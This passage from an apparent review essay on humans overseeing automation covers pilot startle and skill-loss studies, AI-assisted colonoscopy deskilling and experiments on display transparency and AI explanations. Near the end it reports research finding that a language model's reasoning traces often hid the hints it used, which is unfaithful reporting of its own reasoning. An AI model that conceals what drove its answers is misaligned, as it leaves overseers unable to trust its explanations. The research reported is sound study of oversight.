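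The results were mixed. Pilots who had watched stalls develop took an average of 2.36 seconds to respond, compared with 2.49 in the other group. They pushed the nose down somewhat more gently, which could mean that they had better control or that they hesitated. They also felt more time pressure, rating it 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 53.

In a separate test, pilots had to decide whether each of six situations was a stall. Four of the 20 who had started from paused situations mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, while nobody in the other group did. This matters because the Air France 447 pilot may have made the opposite mistake and taken the shaking of a stall for a sign of excessive speed. The researchers' test found the difference between the groups significant (p = 0.035), but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p of about 0.11.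 They also compared many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, and call the study exploratory. The study provides some evidence that watching a stall develop does not slow pilots down, but only weak evidence that it improves their understanding.

### Known failures and new ones

A stall may come without warning, but pilots have learned about stalls and airlines have a procedure for them. Pilots have no such procedure to remember for a failure that nobody has seen. In terms of the model, a pilot has to find the right frame in memory for a known failure but build one for a new failure.

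These experiments mostly test the first problem. Even the landing in the 2018 experiment was only partly new, because pilots had practiced its component faults. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions*, tested 40 two-pilot crews and found that those with startle training flew significantly better in scenarios that differed from the ones they had practiced. But the training covered pitch and power settings for unusual events, and using such settings is much of the standard response to a loss of airspeed data, which was one of the two test scenarios.

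Newer work has the same limit. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, asked 35 instructors to help choose realistic events, so the failures were ones instructors already knew. Trainees strayed further from their assigned speed, height and heading during a stall than during an instrument failure. This difference is weak evidence of how they reasoned, because a stall itself pushes an aircraft off course.

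The experiments are still useful evidence about unanticipated failures, because pilots who struggle to recall a response they practiced an hour earlier will probably find it even harder to invent one. But most of them varied surprise rather than knowledge, so they cannot show whether pilots who understood the aircraft better would have coped better. In addition, scoring pilots on how closely they follow a procedure works only when a correct procedure exists.

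Pilots can prepare for new failures by learning a method that does not depend on the fault. Landman gave 12 pilots a short checklist for surprising events: relax, call out the basic flight readings, describe the problem, and make a plan. In four test scenarios, they planned ahead and made decisions significantly better than 12 pilots without the checklist. But their immediate responses were worse, partly because they tended to start the checklist too early. An airline tried a simpler method, in which pilots slowly turned their heads from the side window across the instruments to their colleague, but very few used it in the simulator. The checklist seems promising for failures that leave time to think, if pilots first get the aircraft under control.

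## Studies of skill loss in pilots and clinicians

Surprise can keep pilots from using a skill they practiced an hour earlier. Automation may also weaken skills gradually, through years of lost practice. Deskilling is a loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation. Researchers have looked for it mainly in airline pilots and in doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel.

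### Lost skill, missing skill and reduced effort

When the controller in the chemical plant fails, an operator may handle the cooling valve badly for several reasons. An operator who once ran the plant by hand may have lost the skill, while one who has only worked with the controller may never have learned it. Another may still have the skill but pay little attention because the controller usually does the work.

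Each explanation predicts a different pattern. Skill lost through disuse should fade gradually in people who once performed well, and should not return until they resume practice. If automation stops people from learning, those who trained with it should do worse unaided than those who trained without it, while veterans should keep their skill. Reduced effort can appear within minutes, and should mostly disappear once people know they are working without the automation. NASA slides on why pilots still have accidents similarly distinguish poor monitoring or understanding, atrophied skills, and general skills that pilots never really acquired.

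Researchers cannot tell these apart from a single test done without the aid. They need earlier scores for the same people or a comparison group, and preferably more tests after the aid has been removed.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped all their flying for four months, then retested them and compared the results with their earlier scores. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and move the controls held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

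Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand with neither. Eleven said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two said they also turned off the flight director.

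The pilots' handling was mostly intact. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8 percent of assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15 percent when flying by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant. When they had to break off a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and autothrottle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off. If disuse were the cause, they should have done worse with both off, because they practiced flying without these aids least. Similar errors during arrivals led Casner and colleagues to suspect that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot.

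The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. None had recently practiced navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, but the group strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, and those five errors averaged 4,686 feet. Their altitude errors when flying arrivals by hand had averaged less than 1,000 feet, so these larger errors look more like forgotten steps than clumsy handling.

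The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures. They introduced errors in the pilot's heading indicator and altimeter, and blocked the airspeed system so that every speed display was wrong in the same way. Pilots had to notice each fault by comparing instruments, and they had more frequent and serious problems with this task too. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work."

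About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Mind wandering during automated flight was associated with performance on the cognitive tasks. This may be because inattentive pilots lose these skills over the years, or because they were less attentive during the test.

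Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had kept practicing, so they showed which skills were weak but not how far those skills had declined. The pilots had probably once learned to navigate by beacon, since all 16 reported considerable training in it.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Gan and Gan note that Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar link between recent flying and manual handling in 2010.

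This is reasonably good evidence that handling skill fades without practice. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, because the pilots knew they had to fly by hand. But they were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average accuracy. A skill can become less precise and still be good enough, though sometimes it may not be. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five maneuvers was below the US standard for certifying airline pilots.

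### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

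Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, from September 8, 2021, to March 9, 2022. They left out each center's first 100 procedures after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

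| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists. The detection rate fell at all four centers, and it fell much further among the five female endoscopists (from 37.5 to 22.4 percent) than among the 14 men (from 25.2 to 22.4 percent), though these groups are too small to establish why.

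The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. Any adenomas that doctors missed may therefore have been mostly the less dangerous kind.

The study's main comparison was between two periods, and other things changed between them. Chance determined only which procedures used AI after its introduction. Some later accounts overstate this design. *AI in medicine* (2026), a review of deskilling among physicians, calls the study a randomized trial.

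### Patients, workload and the authors' replies

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share who were men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent. Men have more adenomas, so the rise in their share should have raised detection, as Budzyń and colleagues point out. The drop in age should have lowered it, but not by much. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. For age alone to cut the detection rate by 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, and the median ages suggest a fall of only a few points.

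Other differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. The researchers did not know the reason for the examination in 37 percent of cases.

The doctors also became busier, as the number of colonoscopies rose 74 percent, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry might withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times.

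The detection rate in procedures with AI was 25.3 percent, below the unaided rate of 28.4 percent before AI arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials had found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points, which would have brought the original rate to about 36.5 percent. A change in patients or workload may have lowered detection in all procedures, or this kind of AI may help less than those trials suggest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that an earlier trial in ordinary practice found no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because using AI had made doctors worse at the unaided procedures that served as the comparison. The Polish data do not show which explanation is right.

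Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged the problems with patients and workload, but replied that the drop remained after adjustment and that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in such a short time for unrelated reasons. That argument also makes lost skill less likely, because these doctors had decades of practice and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided, on days when the AI was off.

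Reduced effort fits better, and the researchers suggested something similar when they wrote that doctors who relied on AI might become less motivated and focused when working without it. In one experiment they cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. In another, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the cause.

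Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommended scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters in the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect was real, but did not return to the changes in patients and workload.

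### Later studies of colonoscopy

A lasting loss of skill from using AI should still be visible after the AI is removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that looked for such a loss at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimeters or more.

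| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three improved. The confidence interval for that group includes a drop from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss.

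Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary drop is what we would expect if the doctors were making less effort. However, the experienced Norwegians had not benefited from AI, so they may never have relied on it. Small adenomas might also account for the Polish result, and the Norwegian study did not count any under 5 millimeters. If doctors lost some skill but regained it within their first few dozen unaided examinations, an average over the whole final phase could hide the loss.

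In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors who, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI. One center installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors whose detection rates were already high continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

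However, three years of experience could have masked some deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial, also notes that the team included developers of the AI. Despite careful matching of patients, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 percent of patients in the rooms without AI and 0.7 percent in the rooms with it. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, which could also have affected the main result.

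There is very little comparable evidence outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The radiology and pathology experiments in *AI in medicine* mostly tested whether clinicians follow wrong AI advice, not how well they work after losing the AI. The review also describes British cytology, where a new screening test cut the number of cell samples to examine by 80 to 85 percent and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to 8. Trainees there have far fewer cases to learn from, but this isn't direct evidence that skills have declined.

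### Learning with an AI's help

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI, so they provide better evidence that AI caused a difference. In 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with access to an AI assistant. According to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster.

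The harm was greatest among engineers who used the AI passively. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the researchers only observed how people used the AI. Engineers who were better at learning may have chosen to use it more actively.

This is a failure to acquire a skill rather than a loss of one, since the participants had never used the library before. Bastani and colleagues found something similar among high-school students. Unrestricted AI help improved students' results during mathematics practice, but they later did worse on unaided work than students who had practiced without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

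The effect may also depend on the task. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI did better in later examinations than those who trained conventionally. The study had only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. Another plausible explanation is that an AI that points at an adenoma teaches a trainee what to look for, while one that writes code leaves the engineer with less to work out.

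Short experiments can also reveal reduced effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension in randomized experiments. Those who used AI and then lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Adults do not forget arithmetic in one sitting, so much of the difference probably reflects people being less willing to work at the problems. If similar effects occur on the job, a test given just after someone loses an aid will exaggerate how much skill they have lost.

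### Rules that require practice

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power do not wait for proof of skill loss before requiring practice. Gan and Gan, whose economic model explains why an organization might let skills fade, summarize the main US rules:

- A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep active status. One who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming.
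- Every licensed reactor operator takes an annual operating test and practices specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary.
- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

Such minimums ensure some contact with the job, but they may not exercise the skills people need in an emergency. A quiet shift counts toward the reactor operator's total even if the automation does nearly everything. The pilot flying Air France 447 had made 16 landings in six months, more than twice the US minimum, but had little practice in handling an aircraft at high altitude. The annual practice of abnormal events prepares people better for emergencies, at least for the kinds that instructors foresee.

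In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights, citing an increase in handling errors. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient in manual flying. The FAA also had limited ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Without that information, it could not know whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had worked.

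### Routine skill and new failures

Most of these studies measured routine performance. A pilot following an approach path or an endoscopist searching for adenomas knows what to look for, but an operator facing an unanticipated failure does not.

A person can have routine skill without being good at diagnosis, or the reverse. The Boeing 747 pilots who struggled with unfamiliar versions of emergencies in 2013 had good routine skill. Diagnosis may also outlast routine skill, as it seemed to for the small system-trained group in the Hull experiment, although that group still had a written guide.

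There are still reasons to expect some connection. A pilot who has to concentrate on keeping the wings level has less attention left to work out what is wrong and, as Bainbridge pointed out, clumsy corrections can obscure the fault.

The instrument failures in the 2014 simulator study come closest to testing diagnosis directly. Pilots had no warning message and had to work out which displays to believe, as the crew of flight 447 did. Their difficulties are a better reason for concern than a slightly less accurate landing approach. But these were known kinds of failure, and pilots are trained to compare instruments. The study does not show how they would have handled a failure that no method from their training could reveal.

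*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, goes further and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." It relies partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which is weak evidence of a lasting loss. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging is more relevant to people who check an AI's code, because debugging means finding the cause of a fault. Their result suggests that people who learn a system mainly through an AI may be less able to diagnose that system's faults, even if they never had a skill to lose.

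## Experiments on transparency and explanations

Training aims to teach people how a system works so that they remember it when they need it. A designer can instead put some of that information on the screen. Human factors researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing and why. When an AI gives advice, researchers usually call this kind of information an explanation. Transparency and explanations both tend to make people trust the machine more, which does not necessarily help them notice when it is wrong.

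### What a transparent display shows

The best-known scheme for such displays is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) describes its three levels. The first shows the automation's goals and proposed actions, the second shows the reasons for them, and the third shows the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

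Suppose the controller in the chemical plant had a display like this when the vessel was half empty and the thermometer hung above the liquid.

| Information | What the operator reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Closing the cooling valve |
| Reason | Thermometer reads 60 °C, target is 80 °C |
| Forecast | 80 °C in ten minutes |
| Uncertainty | Low, because the thermometer's signal is steady |

Each line accurately describes the controller, but none reveals that the reaction is overheating, because the controller is also relying on the bad reading. A level gauge would reveal it by showing that the liquid no longer reached the thermometer. The gauge gives information about the process rather than the automation, and the operator needs such information to judge whether the controller's reasons are good. Researchers often use "transparency" for both kinds of information. *Transparent systems, opaque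 results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) lists raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about the algorithm as forms of transparency.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that in remote operation and network design, "transparent" has the opposite meaning and describes technology that users never notice. They argue that Boeing designed MCAS to be transparent in this sense. Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but merged it with the failure warning for another trim system. Skraaning and colleagues do not want designers to show everything, however, because too much information can overload an operator. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year.

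They are also unconvinced by the three-level model. Designers have put the same information at different levels, sometimes within a single display, and the effects on workload and situation awareness have been weak or inconsistent.

### Two meta-analyses

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), which combined 81 studies, provides the most favorable evidence. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives the main effect sizes.

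| Effect of more transparency on | Routine tasks | When automation fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with transparency makes fewer routine errors than about 85 percent of people without it. When the automation fails, that person does better than about 67 percent of them. Transparency therefore also helps people handle failures, but the benefit is less than half as large in standard deviations, the usual unit for such effects.

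The figures for failures are also hard to reconcile. People depended more on the failing machine, which should have raised the error rate, but the rate fell. The two averages may come from different experiments. The phrase "when automation fails" could also cover both rejecting a wrong recommendation and taking over after a breakdown, which are quite different tasks.

In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reviewed 46 experiments that met stricter criteria and reached a more skeptical conclusion. Rajabiyazdi compared only studies that had added a similar amount of information. One such comparison, of ten experiments, did not establish that transparency improved task performance on average. Ten varied experiments could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the analysis had not yet assessed publication bias or the quality of the studies. Wickens, an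 author of the first meta-analysis, and Jamieson, a mentor on the second, were also involved in the dispute over the lumberjack effect.

An average over all decisions can also hide how often people catch the aid's errors, which matters most when automation fails. Suppose an aid gives 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. Without transparency, a person accepts 70 of the correct ones and rejects 14 of the wrong ones, making 84 good decisions. If a new display leads the person to accept 76 of the correct ones but still reject only 14 of the wrong ones, the total rises to 90 even though the person catches no more errors.

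### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia separates the two. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, considering travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. An automated adviser recommends one but sometimes omits a factor, such as rain on the route, or miscalculates its effect. The more transparent version shows the adviser's score for each vehicle and the factors it included. A participant can catch an omission by noticing that rain is on the map but missing from the adviser's graph.

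*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of these experiments. Transparency made people faster and more accurate overall, but only because they accepted more of the correct advice. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. In one of the six, 73 students accepted 92 percent of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88 percent with the simpler one. They rejected, if anything, slightly fewer of the wrong ones with the fuller display.

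The evidence of the adviser's mistakes was on the screen, so participants probably did not look closely enough. In the two newest experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants choose for each mission whether to see the fuller display. Choosing it carried no penalty, but participants did so on only 41 percent of missions, and having the choice did not make them more accurate.

Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the adviser was right 65 percent of the time, but not when it was right 90 percent of the time. This fits the experiments on complacency, in which people checked a machine less when it was reliable. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023), transparency made people check the automation less often without making them more accurate. The researchers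 counted the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. Participants rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

Showing a machine's uncertainty might help people decide when to check its output. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, whose adviser was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. When it was less confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, so they gained nothing overall. Pharmer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from confidence ratings in a simulated task of steering ships away from collisions. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did find a benefit for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, although many simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence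 was low. Confidence displays help little with an unanticipated failure if the machine cannot detect that conditions have changed, as with the controller in the half-empty vessel, which would report high confidence.

Operators also need time and attention to use the extra information, and they have little of either when dozens of alarms are going off. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency made them more accurate, but it did not offset the harm from having less time. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for people who were good at controlling their attention.

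### Transparency in a nuclear control room

Most of the participants described above were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In the first two, crews performed better with displays that showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that prevent unsafe combinations of actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and a separate display showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with this display. Skraaning and colleagues later cited one of the simulator experiments as an example of transparency overloading operators and distracting them from their main work.

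This automation acted on the plant rather than giving advice, so the results concern how well crews worked alongside it and are not evidence that transparency helps people reject wrong advice. A display for a single controller may help because it adds one fact that operators can immediately connect to the pump or valve that the controller operates. Following a program through a long procedure is more like supervising a colleague and takes attention away from the plant. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

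### Displays that show physical balances

Ecological interface design is Vicente and Rasmussen's method for supporting people even in events that designers did not foresee. It starts with the process rather than the automation, by analyzing what the plant is for and which physical laws constrain it. Designers usually start by listing the failures they expect and deciding what information each one requires, which leaves out any failure that is not on the list. Because water and energy are conserved even when equipment fails, a display that tracks both can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated.

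Suppose 10 kilograms of water a minute enter a tank at 20 °C, and a heater warms the water to 50 °C before it flows out. An automatic outlet valve keeps the level constant. The tank then begins to leak 2 kilograms a minute. The valve closes slightly to maintain the level, and the flow through the outlet falls to 8 kilograms a minute. The level and temperature remain on target, so the automation has masked the leak.

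A mass balance display could show inflow and outflow as two bars, along with how fast the level should be changing as a result. If 10 kilograms a minute flow into the tank and 8 flow out, the tank should be gaining 2 kilograms a minute. If the level is not moving, the operator can see that something is wrong without knowing what.

An energy balance narrows down the possible faults. The heater supplies enough heat each minute to warm 10 kilograms of water by 30 degrees. If the inflow meter were wrong and only 8 kilograms were entering, the same heat would warm them by 37.5 degrees, and the water would leave at 57.5 °C. It leaves at 50 °C, so the inflow is 10 kilograms a minute. Either 2 kilograms a minute are escaping somewhere or the outflow meter reads too low, and someone can check for a leak. The crew at Three Mile Island, who misjudged how much water they had because of their pressurizer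 gauge, could have benefited from a balance like this.

Such a display still needs enough working sensors, and it reveals only faults that upset a balance it shows. If an operator enters the wrong target temperature, every balance will look normal.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested ecological displays with six licensed crews in a simulator of their own type of nuclear plant. They compared these displays with computer versions of the plant's original panels and with an improved version of those panels. They scored only the turbine operators because the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant.

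Each crew went through six scenarios, three that plant procedures could resolve and three with unfamiliar disturbances that no procedure covered. This is one of the few experiments to test professionals on both kinds of fault. An expert watched each operator and awarded points for actions that experts had specified in advance. The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

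In the unfamiliar scenarios, the ecological displays had a clear advantage before the alarm. They made little difference in the familiar ones, as Rasmussen's levels would predict. They also made little difference to how operators dealt with an unfamiliar disturbance after the alarm, although the theory predicts a benefit there too. All the crews had the same alarms, which may have given everyone enough warning to catch up. Finding the right response may also require knowledge that a balance does not supply. The system training at Hull helped more clearly with control than with diagnosis, which is nearly the opposite result.

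The result is an interaction between display, scenario type and phase, and an interaction that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Only six operators used each display in each type of scenario, once each, and the expert could presumably see which display they were using. Lau and colleagues cite evidence that expert ratings like these agree well with simulator logs. They also mention an earlier petrochemical simulator study, with professional operators, that supported many of the laboratory findings. The result is encouraging evidence that a display can help people detect a failure for which they have no procedure, but the experiment needs repeating with more crews.

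### Explanations of AI advice

Early experiments gave little support to many people's expectation that explanations would help users catch an AI's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see exactly how a simple model turned an apartment's features into a price were better at predicting the model's estimates, but worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake it made on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

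The result shows that a person can understand the automation without understanding the situation it is handling. The participants had a better mental model of the automation but did not look closely enough at the apartment. An operator might similarly study the controller's reasons and forget to look at the vessel.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

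*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation, which was a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. A deliberately biased model, which might for example diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The heat maps could hint at the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease, but few clinicians seem to have used this clue.

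In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, which had a similar outcome, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. They saw the model's decision rules, the weight it gave each measurement, or both. There was no evidence that seeing these explanations made the students rely on the model more appropriately or perform better, though a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

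Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which might be easier to check than a heat map but is also more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

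Many newer models also write out a reasoning trace, a long text in which they work through the problem before answering. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier steps in a trace had influenced a later one. Readers were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The study did not test whether traces help people find wrong answers, and people might still spot a false statement in a trace without knowing which steps mattered.

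The pattern from the earlier experiments has largely held with language models. An explanation alone makes people agree with the model more, and they catch more of its errors mainly when the explanation gives them something to check or contains a visible flaw.

People who oversee AI still ask for explanations. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts checked an AI's grading of student tests. They wanted to know more about how the AI made its decisions, and those who tried to check every answer found it frustrating. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that transparency and explainability "may be prerequisites for effective oversight." Such information may well be necessary for some kinds of oversight, but the experiments suggest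 it is seldom sufficient.

### When an explanation helps someone catch an error

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less work than redoing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes that an AI had tried to solve. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they were given explanations, provided the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations helped much less when checking them took about as much work as solving the maze.

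Because checking takes time, the same explanation can also be useful with one machine and ignored with another. Suppose that redoing a task takes 10 minutes and an undetected error creates 500 minutes of later work. If the AI is wrong once in 100 tasks, its errors create an average of 5 minutes of work per task, so redoing every task is not worthwhile. An explanation that takes 2 minutes to check and reveals 80 percent of errors prevents an average of 4 minutes of later work, so a sensible person would check it. If the AI improves until it is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, checking prevents only 0.4 minutes of work on average, and the same person would stop. Gegoff and colleagues' participants behaved much like this.

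The explanation must also reflect what actually drove the output. The vehicle adviser's graph did this by design, so if the adviser overlooked the rain, the rain was missing from the graph. A separate program that wrote a plausible justification for each recommendation might have mentioned the rain anyway and hidden the mistake. Language models can also produce plausible justifications that don't reflect how they reached their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. To a reader, the other traces would have looked like independent arguments for answers that the model had partly taken from the hints.

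A faithful explanation can still fail to expose an error, as the controller's account of the half-empty vessel did. To catch that kind of error, people need evidence that does not depend on the machine being right, such as a level gauge, a mass balance or an original source. In signal detection terms, such evidence can raise *d′* because it looks different when the advice is wrong. A fluent argument that sounds equally good whether the advice is right or wrong only makes people accept the advice more often. Sources help only if people open them and they bear on the claim, so a long list of citations can also persuade people without helping them detect errors.

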